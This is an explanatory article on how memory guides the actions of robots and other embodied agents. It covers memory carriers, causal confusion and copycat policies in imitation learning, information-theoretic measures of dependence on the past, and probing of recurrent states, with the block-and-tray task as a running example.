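# Explaining how memory guides the actions of robots and other embodied agents

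## What an embodied agent's memory is, and what it means to explain its effect

An embodied agent is a system that senses a physical or simulated world through a body and acts in it. Examples include household robots and simulated arms in a physics engine. Such an agent often has to act on something it saw or did earlier and can no longer observe, such as which closed cabinet holds a mug or how many scoops are already in the pot. Its memory is whatever it retains from the past and can still use. That may be numbers inside a neural network, a few stored camera frames, a page of notes or a map of the house.

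Explaining the effect of this memory means saying what it contributed to a particular action. Suppose a robot carries a block to the left-hand tray. It may have gone there because its memory recorded that the block came from that tray, or it may have been going to go left anyway. Someone who has to repair the robot or work next to it needs to know which, but can't tell by watching because the movement looks the same in both cases.

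### Observing, writing, reading, acting

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?*, describe the basic cycle of a robot controlled by a large language model. The model picks physical skills, such as opening a drawer, and a separate controller handles the motors. The robot first observes, receiving camera images, detected objects, messages from the user and feedback on whether the last skill worked. It then writes to memory, where either a model turns the observation into a memory record (one separately stored item) or the system stores the camera frame unchanged. When a task requires something from the past, the model reads by querying the store and getting some records back into its context. The robot then acts, which changes what it will observe next. For example, opening a drawer reveals its contents, and driving to another room takes the previous room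 out of view.

*MEMORA* (2026) puts the cycle into two functions:

$$m_t = \mathrm{write}(m_{t-1}, o_t) \quad \text{and, later,} \quad d = \mathrm{read}(m, x).$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, and $m_t$ is the memory after that observation. When a goal or situation $x$ comes up later, reading the current memory $m$ gives the decision $d$. Separating writing from reading matters for explanation because either can cause a wrong action, and the writing happens before anyone knows what the reading will need. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a text record lists several mugs on a counter but omits their colours. When the user later asks for a particular mug, even a careful reading of the record cannot recover its colour.

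An agent sometimes needs to remember a fact that was never visible. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that tries a top drawer and finds it locked. A photograph of the drawer would show nothing unusual, so the robot needs a record of the failed attempt to avoid trying it again.

Software agents have memories too, but they can recover forgotten information more easily than robots can. A coding agent can usually reopen a file, while a robot may have to drive back through the house and open cabinets. If somebody has moved the objects in the meantime, the robot can no longer observe the earlier arrangement.

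### Why the present is sometimes not enough

A robot could do without memory if its current observation always determined the right action. Many robot policies rely on this premise, called the Markov assumption. (A policy is the learned function that turns the agent's inputs, including any memory, into actions.) *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to the case where the assumption fails, which is modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the world has a state $s_t$, but the agent receives only an observation $o_t$, which may not fully determine the state. The agent's history is everything it has seen and done so far, $h_t = (o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) stresses that actions belong in this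 history as much as images do, because what the robot did has changed both the world and what it will see next. The paper objects to the habit of treating robot memory as a problem of picking good frames.

This difficulty is called perceptual aliasing, which *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* credits to work by Chrisman in 1992. Two situations look the same but call for different actions because of what happened before. *UniMem* (2026) defines it as occurring when a set of demonstrations contains two steps $i$ and $j$ with nearly identical observations, $o_i \approx o_j$, at which the task history requires different actions, $a_i \neq a_j$. It also happens on real robots, where *MemoryVAM* (2026) reports ambiguous camera images at the decisive moments of several tasks, including a shell game.

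*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) shows why an agent without the right memory must fail at some tasks. It considers two histories with the same last observation and a yes-or-no bet about what follows. The probability of "yes" is at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$ after one history and at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$ after the other, for some margin $\gamma$ above zero. If the agent's memory has the same content after both histories, it must treat them alike and so errs on at least one. An agent that does well on both must therefore have a memory that distinguishes them. The theorem supports inferring memory content from good performance but not the reverse, which is where most of the difficulty in explaining robot memory lies.

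However, aliasing alone does not prove that a memory would help. *DSSP* (2026) gives two exceptions for policies that learn by imitating an expert. The look-alike situations may require the same action, or the expert may have relied on something missing from the recorded history, in which case remembering the whole recording would still not determine which action to take.

### The block and the trays

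A small task illustrates all of this. A robot takes a block from one of several trays, puts it down in the middle of the table and presses a button. It must then return the block to its original tray, but by now all the trays are empty and look alike.

The version of the task in *SAM2Act* (2025) has four patches on the table, one block and one button. *RMBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for a simulated two-armed robot and worked out how much memory it needs, measured as the smallest number of past observations that a policy must keep to act optimally. This task needs only one, an observation of the table before the robot moved the block. That is the minimum for any task that requires memory, which makes this task a good place to start. If nobody can explain what memory contributed here, they are unlikely to be able to explain it in harder tasks.

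Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, turn the task into a comparison. They generate two pasts, both legitimate runs of the task. In one the block came from tray A, and in the other it came from tray B. Both pasts lead to exactly the same current input, which is everything the policy receives at the decision except its memory: the images, the position of the robot's body, the instruction and the state of the controller. Nothing in the current input favours A or B. The warranted action, the one that the robot's actual past makes correct, is to go to A after the first past and to B after the second.

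### What kind of policy makes the choice

These policies are mostly vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Engineers take a model already trained on large amounts of images and text and train it further on robot data to turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues note in *MEM*, a memory system from the company Physical Intelligence, that many of the best current VLAs have no memory and act only on the current observation. Such a policy can do no better than guess on the tray task.

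A VLA usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of actions from a single query, rather than one motor command at a time. Mem-0, the policy of Chen and colleagues, produces 30 steps at once, each with 16 numbers for the two arms. In *RoboMME*, Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) train their policies to predict 20 steps, and the robot executes the first 16 before querying the policy again. So the smallest thing to explain is a short stretch of movement. If that stretch covers only lifting the block, the motion may be nearly the same for trays A and B, with the paths separating later.

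The movement also depends on chance. To produce a chunk, Mem-0 starts from random noise and reshapes it into a movement in eight steps. A number called the random seed determines the starting noise, so two seeds can give different movements even with the same images and memory. To compare the effects of two memories, one therefore has to use the same seed for both, then repeat the comparison with other seeds, because the result may depend on the seed.

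### Where the past can be kept

Embodied agents commonly store information about the past in five forms, which differ a good deal in what a person can see by inspecting them.

A recurrent state is a fixed-size set of numbers that the network updates as observations come in and feeds back to itself. In *MemBodied* (2026), it persists from one query of the policy to the next, influences every action chunk, and resets to a learned starting value when a new episode begins. It takes in features of the observations and outputs other numbers that shape the action. Nothing in the state is labelled "tray A". If it contains the block's origin, that information is spread across the numbers, and only further analysis can recover it.

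When memory consists of past frames in the context, the policy receives earlier camera images together with the current one. Images take a lot of computation to process, so designers limit how much of them the policy receives. Torne and colleagues train with six observations one second apart and extend this to as many as 18 frames covering 54 seconds. Dai and colleagues allow 512 visual tokens (the pieces into which the model cuts an image) and either drop patches that have barely changed or sample frames evenly over the episode. A person can check whether the remaining frames show the block on its original tray, but can't tell from the frames alone what the network extracts from them. *ReMem-VLA* (2026) raises the objection that any fixed window loses whatever falls out of it.

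An external store keeps separate records outside the network, and a retrieval step fetches the ones that seem relevant. This helps with explanation because one can list the records and, if the system keeps a log, see which ones it fetched before the robot moved. However, *ReMem-VLA* warns that distractors can mislead retrieval. Separate records also aren't always readable. Mem-0 keeps a one-slot "anchor" from the first moment of the current subtask, which is the natural place to record where the block came from, but the slot holds an encoded image, which is again just numbers.

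Text notes are the easiest form of memory to read. In Torne and colleagues' system, a high-level part of the policy keeps rewriting a summary of what has happened so far. They train it to compress, so that a sentence about a light green, a dark blue and a bright yellow bowl becomes one about three bowls in a cabinet. For the tray task, the summary must keep the right details, since a note like "I picked up the block" is true but useless. The notes also affect movement only indirectly. The high-level part reads them and issues a short instruction. The low-level part, which moves the arms, receives that instruction, the task goal and recent frames, but not the notes.

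A map records where things are, often as a scene graph, with objects as nodes and relations such as "on" or "inside" as links between them. It stores detected objects and their positions, and returns an object's last known place in a form that anyone can check. In the system that Liang and colleagues built, moving a book from the bed to the desk replaces the old entry with the new one. This helps a robot that has to find the book, but it would make the robot fail the tray task, which depends on the old entry. The system also keeps a log of events in order, which would preserve the old information.

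Most working systems use more than one kind of carrier. Mem-0 combines its anchor with a sliding window of recent encoded images and a list of finished subtasks, each with a text description and a final image. Information about the tray of origin may be stored in two of these places or in none, and finding it in one does not show which one the policy relied on.

### The problem as the field states it

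*Neural Brain* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of embodied agents that uses the human brain as its template, lists "Interpretability of Memory-Guided Decision Making" as an open challenge. The survey's discussion of memory ends with this challenge, after covering the trade-off between learning new things and keeping old ones, the poor links between different kinds of memory, and the resources that large memory stores require.

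The paper argues that modern memory systems generalise well but remain largely opaque. The problem is worst in end-to-end models that join a large memory store to a transformer policy (the type of network behind most current language models), where it is difficult to trace how earlier experience influences the present decision. This matters in practice when people work alongside robots and have to understand and anticipate their actions. Symbolic memories, such as graphs and written plans, partly help, since people can read them, but according to the paper they rarely scale or combine smoothly with systems that learn from perception.

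This diagnosis is plausible, and the carriers above support it, since the ones that are easier to read keep less detail. But the survey reports no experiment that tests it, and "influence" is ambiguous because a memory can influence a decision without improving it. The kind of influence has to be clear before anyone can trace it.

### Four questions about one decision

The tray task separates four things that "the robot used its memory" tends to run together.

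A researcher can check whether text notes record a past fact, such as which tray a block came from, by reading them. With a recurrent state, the researcher can train a separate small predictor, called a probe, to guess the tray from the state's numbers. If the probe succeeds, the tray is decodable, meaning it can be recovered from the state. The policy may still ignore information that is in memory, so a robot with "the block came from tray A" in its notes can drive to tray B.

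To test whether memory changes the action, one can keep the current input and the random seed fixed, give the policy the memory from the other past, and compare the two action chunks. The chunks may well differ, but the difference could be only that the arm swings a little wider on its way to the same tray.

Memory leads the robot to the warranted action only if the robot goes to A after a past that warrants A and to B after a past that warrants B. Testing only one past is not enough, since a policy that always goes to A passes the A test without any memory. A large change in action between the two pasts is not enough either, because a policy that goes to B when A is warranted and to A when B is warranted responds strongly to its memory but is wrong every time.

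An average doesn't show whether the policy does this every time. A policy that is right in three cases out of four might be reliable for three trays and fail on the fourth, or it might have a 75% chance of being right at each decision. The difference matters to a person standing next to the robot. Telling the two apart takes repeated trials over both pasts, several seeds and different trays, which Zhang and colleagues have built into a formal audit.

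If a policy picks the correct tray after each of the two pasts, with the current input and the seed identical, then its memory must have caused the change in action, because nothing else differed. But we can't infer where the arm will go just because a probe can decode the tray from the memory or a person can read it in a note.

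## Why the effect of memory on an action is hard to isolate

The two-tray comparison holds everything except the memory fixed, but in an ordinary recording of a robot at work, many things change together from one moment to the next, and some of them carry the same information as the memory. Scores don't settle the question either. A policy's score can rise for other reasons when memory is added, so the rise doesn't prove that the policy uses its memory, although Zhang and colleagues describe this conclusion as a tempting shortcut. An unchanged score also doesn't prove that the policy ignored the past.

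### The same information in several places

A camera that takes ten pictures a second records almost the same picture each time, so a robot that holds a cube still for two seconds produces twenty near-copies. Suppose a researcher deletes one frame that shows a block on tray A, and the robot still goes to A. The policy may have been using that frame, but could get the same information from the one next to it. Each frame therefore seems to have no effect when tested alone, even though deleting all of them would leave the policy with no basis for choosing a tray. *Gated Memory Policy* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this overlap to save computation. Its policy keeps one image for every eight past actions, so it stores only 15 images with 120 remembered actions.

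Information about the past is also available outside memory, in the robot's posture and in the objects it has moved. If the arm waits a little further to the left after taking a block from the left-hand tray, the current input already shows which tray the block came from. Gao and colleagues had to guard against this in MemMimic, a set of simulated and real tasks that require memory. In one task, Match Color, a robot lifts a cube out of one of four coloured bins and pauses for two seconds while the simulator shuffles the colours. The robot must then drop the cube into the bin that now has the original colour. The researchers randomised the starting, grasping and dropping poses but fixed the pose of the pause, so that it could not leak information to a policy without memory.

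They took a similar precaution in a real task, where a robot puts a cup on a saucer and later returns it to where it stood. For any given saucer position, the cup's handle always pointed the same way, whichever side the cup started on. Otherwise the policy could have learned to infer the starting place from the handle instead of remembering it. Such precautions only remove the cues that researchers anticipate. In a real kitchen, a robot that seems to remember which cabinet it searched may just be responding to a door it left ajar.

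### Between writing and reading

A robot may need information long after seeing it. In a longer version of Match Color, Gao and colleagues made the robot wait between 5 and 600 seconds, or up to 6,000 frames, before the final colours appeared. Their policy, whose buffer could hold 6,000 images and 6,000 actions, still succeeded in 99% of trials.

So a policy can still succeed after a long delay, but the delay makes a failure harder to explain. The robot's behaviour when it sees the colour doesn't show whether it has stored that information, and the mistake may only appear ten minutes later. The error could have occurred in storing the colour or in retrieving it. With a recurrent state, it could also have occurred in any of the thousands of updates in between.

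A compressed record may also have lost the fact when it was written, like the note that listed the mugs without their colours. *ECoMEM* (2026), a memory system for robot control, gives the example of a robot that must press a button three times. The scene may look the same after the first press as after the third, but the correct next action differs. A record that says "pressed the button" would be true but would omit the count. If the robot then presses a fourth time, the policy may have read its record correctly, and someone who examines only that press would blame the policy for an error made when the record was written.

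When a network learns its own summary, nobody has specified what the summary should contain. Researchers often train the memory and the policy together on the action loss, which is the error between the predicted actions and those in the demonstrations. *Divide-and-Remember* (2026) defends this approach on the grounds that memory only has to be sufficient for the policy. Once the observation $o_t$ and the memory $m_t$ are known, the rest of the history $h_t$ should give no further information about the expert's action $a_t$:

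$$I(a_t; h_t \mid o_t, m_t) = 0.$$

*Memory Without Curation* (2026) objects that the action loss supervises memory only indirectly, so nothing explicitly makes the memory preserve information from each part of the history. *ECoMEM* avoids this problem by fixing in advance how the system writes its records and training only the part that reads them. Sufficiency is a reasonable aim for a robot that has to finish a task, but it is less helpful for explaining an action, because a summary can be sufficient on the demonstrations by keeping information that merely correlates with the right action.

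### Lucky guesses and repaired mistakes

Many policies draw their movements partly at random, so a robot can do the right thing by luck. Gao and colleagues tested a standard policy on Match Color, giving it only the last 16 steps, or 1.6 seconds. This history was too short to show which bin the cube came from, so the robot dropped the cube into a random one. With four bins, a guess is right about a quarter of the time, and on video a lucky guess looks the same as remembering.

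A policy without memory can also take the same intermediate action every time. *Skills in Weights, Memory in Code* (2026) explains that if identical observations call for incompatible actions, a policy that sees only the current observation has to average them. In another MemMimic task, a real robot casts an object so that it slides to a stop between two lines. The best speed is 1.4 metres per second on slippery Teflon and 2.2 on electrical tape, and the robot has to infer the friction from earlier attempts. Without any history, the policy always cast at 1.8 metres per second, halfway between the two best speeds, and failed in 95% of episodes.

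Later corrections can hide a wrong decision. In a simulated pushing task, the robot gets six attempts to push a cube with unknown friction into a box, and Gao and colleagues count the episode as a success if the last three attempts succeed. Suppose the first push overshoots, and the robot misreads its memory and pushes even harder on the second. If it recovers by the fourth attempt, the episode still counts as a full success. This scoring suits a task about learning from mistakes, but it doesn't measure whether memory guided the second push. On a physical robot, small variations in grip and friction also cause differences that have nothing to do with memory.

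### Causal confusion and copycat policies

Most of the policies discussed so far learn by imitation, which means predicting what an expert did from what the expert could see. A policy can predict these actions well by relying on cues that don't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This matches the recorded driving very well, but only because braking turns on the light. When the network drives the car itself, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it can't use the light to decide when to start braking.

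This failure is called causal confusion. In the demonstrations, many things correlate with the expert's actions without causing them. Once the policy controls the robot, its own actions determine what the robot sees next, and those correlations may no longer hold. A memory adds many such correlations because it contains traces of the robot's recent actions.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input of policies for two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. All the policies reached almost zero error on demonstrations held back from training. But when run on the tasks themselves, the policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered both the error on held-back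 demonstrations and the game score.

The paper also cites another group's results from a realistic driving game. The policies used the same network, except that some also received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back driving (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
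| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Interventions and collisions varied a good deal, but the difference was in the same direction on all three driving measures. Anyone who judged these policies by how well they predicted recorded driving would have concluded that history helped.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) narrowed the problem down to one cause, the expert's previous action. For example, a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. The recording contains a long run of "brake" followed by a long run of "throttle". A policy that always repeats the previous action matches the recording at every step except the one where the light changes, but on the road it would keep braking and never set off. Even a policy that isn't given the previous action can often infer it by comparing the last two frames.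 Wen, Lin and colleagues expect copying when successive expert actions are strongly correlated and past actions are easy to recover from the observation history.

One test for copying used six simulated bodies that had to walk, hop or reach. For each body, a small network was trained to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone. If the imitator copies its previous actions, its next action should be easier to predict this way than the expert's. That was true for all six bodies. For the hopping robot, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the imitator. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some running robots never started to move.

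Even so, adding a second frame improved the reward in five of the six environments. The history gave the policy information it needed, such as how fast a joint was moving, but also made copying possible. The reward measures only the net effect, so it can rise even when the policy copies a good deal.

To remove the shortcut, Wen and colleagues trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to prevent this. The features could still keep any information that the previous action shared with the correct next one. With an additional penalty on excess information, this raised the walking robot's reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. The gain was not significant when the policies worked from images, as most current robots do. De Haan and colleagues had tried out policies that ignored different parts of the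 input and kept the one that earned the most reward, but they had validated this remedy only in simplified settings.

Both papers belong to an earlier generation of robot learning, and their figures don't show how often a current VLA copies its own past actions. But researchers are still working on the problem. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, describes Past Action Leakage Regularization, a change to training meant to keep the policy from overfitting to leaked information about the past. *ECoMEM* cites the two earlier papers as its reason for not letting a network learn what to store.

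### A gate that switches memory off

Gao and colleagues respond by giving the policy access to its history only when it seems to need it. A small network, the memory gate, looks at the current image and the robot's posture and outputs $\mu_t$, which is either 0 or 1. If $z$ is the policy's internal representation of the movement it is planning and $r$ is what it has read from its history, the next layer receives

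$$\bar{z} = z + \mu_t r.$$

With $\mu_t = 0$, the history contributes nothing. When the researchers trained the gate together with the policy, it tended to stay open, because more history almost always reduces the error on the training data. So they first trained two policies, one with memory and one without, and compared their errors on demonstrations neither had trained on. They labeled a moment as requiring memory if the error without memory was more than ten times the error with it. They then trained the gate to predict these labels, froze it, and trained the final policy.

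They also add noise to the remembered actions so that the policy can't depend on an exact record of what it just did. This noise decreases along with the noise in the movement the policy is generating, and the remembered actions are always one step less noisy than that movement.

On MemMimic, the resulting policy had an average success rate 30.1% higher than other policies with long histories. It also remained competitive on RoboMimic, whose tasks don't require memory, while most policies with long histories got worse there. The gate was closed 73% of the time in Match Color and 58% in the pushing task. But the gate isn't always necessary, since an ordinary policy with a long history solved Match Color every time. The authors recommend adding it only when there are clear signs of overfitting.

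If the gate is closed, the remembered frames and actions can't have influenced that chunk directly. An open gate is harder to interpret because its labels come from prediction error on demonstrations, and de Haan and colleagues showed that a confused policy can have a very low error there. In principle, the gate could open because copying works well on the demonstrations. This doesn't seem to have happened in the plotted RoboMimic task, where the two errors were similar throughout, and the tenfold threshold probably helps prevent it.

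Gao and colleagues also plot the attention weights, which indicate how strongly the network draws on each remembered moment. At step 80 of one Match Color episode, as the robot was about to place the cube, the largest weight was on step 48, when the colours first appeared. Networks sometimes put a large weight on the first item regardless of its content, so the researchers delayed showing the colours until the robot approached the cube. This is good evidence that the policy was reading the relevant frame, but it doesn't show that a different colour in that frame would have led the robot to place the cube in a different bin.

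### Measuring dependence on the past

One can also set aside how the memory works and ask how much the past helps to predict the action once the current input is known. Information theory measures this as the conditional mutual information:

$$I(A; H \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( P(A \mid X, H) \,\|\, P(A \mid X) \big) \right].$$

$A$ is the action, $H$ the history and $X$ the current input. $P(A \mid X, H)$ is the probability of each action after a particular past, and $P(A \mid X)$ is that probability averaged over all the pasts that could have led to the same input. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far apart these two distributions are, in bits if the logarithms are base 2. If it is zero, knowing the past doesn't help predict the action once the current input is known.

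In the two-tray case, let both pasts be equally likely and the current input identical. Take a policy that goes to the correct tray 75% of the time after either past. Averaged over the two pasts, it goes to each tray half the time, so its dependence on the past is

$$0.75 \log_2 \frac{0.75}{0.5} + 0.25 \log_2 \frac{0.25}{0.5} \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}.$$

The same calculation for other policies gives the following values.

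| Policy | Correct after past A | Correct after past B | Correct overall | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Usually right after both pasts | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| Right after A, guesses after B | 100% | 50% | 75% | 0.31 bits |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 bit |
| Always wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 bit |

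The policy that is always wrong depends on the past exactly as much as the one that is always right. The formula doesn't include which tray is correct, so no amount of dependence can show that a policy uses its memory correctly. The table also contains two policies with the same overall success rate but different amounts of dependence, so neither number determines the other.

*Divide-and-Remember* applies the same formula to the expert's actions instead. This measures how much the task requires the policy to know about the past, which is 1 bit for the two trays. A robot's actions can depend on the past by exactly that much even if it puts every block on the wrong tray.

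Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, estimated this quantity from behaviour alone. They trained a well-known type of game-playing network on 49 Atari games and recorded 10,000 games of each. The network received the last four frames, so it had a perfect memory of the three before the current one. For each step back in time, the researchers calculated how much additional information it gave about the action:

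$$M_i = I(A_t; Z_{t-i} \mid X_t, Z_{t-i+1:t-1}),$$

where $Z$ stands for the observation, action and reward at a past step. Estimates like this can come out above zero by chance, so they repeated each calculation 100 times with randomly drawn actions and counted a result only if it reached the 95th of those values in ascending order. The use of past frames differed sharply from game to game.

They also proved that these values give a lower limit on memory. If $C(\pi)$ is the smallest number of distinct memory states with which any agent could behave like policy $\pi$, then

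$$\sum_{i \geq 1} M_i \leq \log C(\pi).$$

One bit of dependence in the tray task therefore requires at least two memory states, whether the robot is always right or always wrong. The robot may store far more than this minimum, since a choice between two trays can reveal at most one bit.

The method requires discrete observations and actions that recur often enough to count, but camera images almost never repeat exactly. The overlaps described earlier also affect its measurements. If two successive frames both show the block on its tray, the older one adds no information to the newer one, so its $M_i$ is zero even if the network reads it. If the arm's posture reveals the tray, the measured dependence on the past is zero, even for a policy that uses its memory and ignores posture. If the analyst leaves posture out of $X$, a policy that only reads its posture appears to have a memory. Dann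 and colleagues only observed their agents. As a next step, they suggest manipulating what an agent sees.

### When irrelevant history affects behaviour

In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) control what the agent can see. They built ten simple video games, each in two versions with the same underlying rules and controls. One version shows everything that matters on the screen, and the other hides part of it. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means learning from the rewards they earn instead of from demonstrations.

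The paired versions make it possible to split up a score. The *observability gap* is how much worse an agent with memory does when part of the game is hidden. The *memory bias* is how much its score changes in the fully visible game, where memory isn't needed, compared with an agent without memory. By these definitions,

$$\text{score with hidden parts} = \text{score without memory, all visible} + \text{bias} - \text{gap}.$$

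Two of the seven memory designs tested, GDN and MinGRU, had almost the same average score in the hidden games, 0.469 and 0.471, so they would seem equally good if only scores were compared. But GDN's gap was 0.090 smaller and its bias 0.091 more negative. GDN was apparently better at inferring what was hidden, and some other drawback of adding it, such as harder training, cancelled the advantage.

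A further test measured how much small changes to each earlier frame altered the agents' estimates of future reward. In a fully visible game, only the current screen should affect these estimates, but frames from the first two-thirds of the episode had a significant effect in every game and with every memory design. This happened even though the networks had a connection that let them bypass the memory. The paper calls this value smearing, because the agent spreads credit for future reward over history that has no bearing on it.

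Wang and colleagues tested whether value smearing is harmful, harmless or even useful because it makes any single bad frame less important. They added noise to one past frame and looked at what the agent did later. In a pole-balancing game, the noise could still change the chosen action 50 and 100 steps afterwards. Shuffling the first few frames of an episode also changed the agents' behaviour. The frames themselves were unaltered, so the cause had to be the memory and not the part of the network that processes images. The cause of an action may therefore be an irrelevant glitch that disappeared from view long before.

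These agents were small networks that learned simple games from scratch, and the experiments did not include large pretrained models. The paper suggests that value smearing is one reason why adding memory lowered scores in the fully visible games, but does not prove it.

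## Reading what a recurrent memory contains

The simplest way to read a recurrent state is to look at its unlabelled numbers as they change. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) displays the memory of a game-playing agent as a heat map. Each row is one of 128 units (the individual numbers in the state), each column is a time step, and the colour runs from blue for negative values to orange for positive ones. Beside the heat map, an analyst can replay what the agent saw, where it went and how probable each action was. The agent had to find and collect four items in a fixed order in a walled 3D environment, starting with green armour and then red armour.

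Three researchers who build such agents each explored the tool for 35 minutes. One found a unit that turned from blue to orange when the green armour came into view, and thought it indicated that the agent had seen the green armour. After looking at other episodes, he decided that it indicated having seen either armour, and also having collected the green one. Another researcher saw the agent enter the same dead end twice and concluded that its memory did not contain the dead end. This doesn't follow, because the memory could have contained the dead end without affecting where the agent went. Jaunet and colleagues treat such readings as hypotheses to test outside the tool. This caution is justified because, among 128 units, some are likely to change at about the moment an analyst finds interesting.

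### How a probe works

Probing replaces the analyst's judgement with a predictor whose accuracy researchers can measure. In the tray task, a researcher would run the policy through many episodes and save its recurrent state $h_t$ at every step. The simulator tracks every object, so it can supply a label $y_t$ for each state, such as the tray the block came from. The policy never receives these labels.

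The researcher then freezes the policy and trains the probe on these pairs of states and labels. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$P(y_t = A \mid h_t) = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on episodes it was not trained on. Splitting the data by individual steps would be a mistake because neighbouring steps of one episode are nearly identical, so the probe could do well just by recognising the episode.

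Even a high score on new episodes means little without a comparison. One control is an untrained network with the same design, led along the same path. Its random weights still mix the inputs into its state, so a probe can often recover facts from it. If the probe does equally well on both networks, training did not put the fact in the trained policy's state.

Another control is to shuffle the labels among the states and retrain the probe. This breaks any connection between states and labels, so the score on new episodes shows what the probe can achieve by chance, and the score on the training episodes shows how much it can memorise.

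If the current input also reveals the tray, for example through the arm's posture, a probe may recover the tray from the state even though the state retains nothing from the past. Training another predictor on the current input alone would show whether that input is enough to predict the tray. A flexible probe can also compute quantities that the policy may never compute, such as the distance between the robot and its goal when the state contains their positions.

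### Navigation without sight

The best-known study of this kind, *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023), trained agents without cameras in 3D scans of real buildings, so vision could not supply the answer. An agent had to reach a point defined relative to its start, such as five metres north and two metres west. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. It sensed its position and heading relative to the start but had no sense of touch, so it could discover a wall only by failing to move.

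The agent used an LSTM, a common recurrent network, with a state of 3,072 numbers and no component designed for maps. It learned from rewards for approaching and reaching the goal, over about two billion steps in 483 scanned scenes. In 18 new scenes, it reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. An agent with a depth camera reached it in 94.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

The blind agent took longer routes than the sighted one, though. It scored 62.9% on an efficiency measure called SPL, while the sighted agent scored 83.0%. SPL gives a failed episode zero and a successful one the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. A simple algorithm that heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits did worse than both agents. It scored only 46%, even when it was told each time it hit a wall whether left or right was better.

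To find out how far back memory mattered, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt the agent's state at every step from only the last $k$ observations, starting from zeros. With $k = 1$, the agent almost never succeeded. Its performance kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000 steps, during which it travelled 89 metres on average. The exact figure is uncertain because the rebuilt state is that of an agent that started partway along the route, and such an agent might have moved differently. The researchers therefore also trained agents whose memory was limited to a fixed number of steps. Agents limited to 256 steps, the longest limit that was feasible to train, still performed worse than agents with unlimited memory.

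A linear probe of the agent's memory state could tell whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. Using only ten of the state's 3,072 numbers, the probe still reached 96%. The agent had evidently learned to detect collisions without a sensor for them. This takes very little memory, because the agent only has to detect that a forward action barely changed its position.

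Recovering a map requires a larger, non-linear decoder. The researchers trained one to draw a floor plan from the agent's final state, showing where it is possible to walk within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by dividing the area where the predicted and true free space overlap by the total area the two cover. The average score was 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for an untrained one led along the same path. Some of the detail came from the decoder's general knowledge of buildings. For instance, when the agent had followed one wall, the decoder often added a parallel wall to make a corridor. But the decoder had the same opportunity to learn about buildings when working from the untrained agent's state, so the difference between the scores must come from the trained agent's memory.

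Other decoders estimated where the agent had been earlier in the episode. As a control, the researchers trained a second set of decoders on states from the wrong episodes. For positions 100 steps earlier, the error was 1.0 metre with the correct states and 3.2 metres with the wrong ones. The decoders were less accurate for detours that looped back on themselves, which suggests that the memory kept less information about unhelpful parts of the route.

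The decoders also predicted, better than chance, where the agent would be ten steps later. The memory can't have recorded something that had not happened yet, so the decoders were presumably using information about where the agent was heading. Successful decoding therefore does not prove that the memory contains a record of the decoded event.

The map result did not clearly carry over to agents with a depth camera. On the overlap measure, the decoder scored slightly higher with the untrained agent's memory (42.9%) than with the trained agent's (40.1%). On a measure that gives free and blocked space equal weight, it scored higher with the trained agent's memory (61.8%) than with the untrained agent's (53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that a map develops only when the agent has no easier way to solve the task. Most robots have cameras, so the floor plans decoded from the blind agents'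 memory are weak evidence about what a robot's memory contains.

### Information that the policy ignores

Ravichander and colleagues stated the main objection to probing in 2021: what a probe finds need not be what the model uses. A probe learns its own weights, while the policy acts through different ones. Suppose that the layer that chooses the action multiplies the state by a matrix $W$, and that changing the tray of origin shifts the state by $\delta$. If

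$$W\delta = 0,$$

then $W(h + \delta) = Wh$, and the action stays the same however easily a probe can read the tray. (The shift could still matter later if the network carries it forward and turns it into something that $W$ does respond to.)

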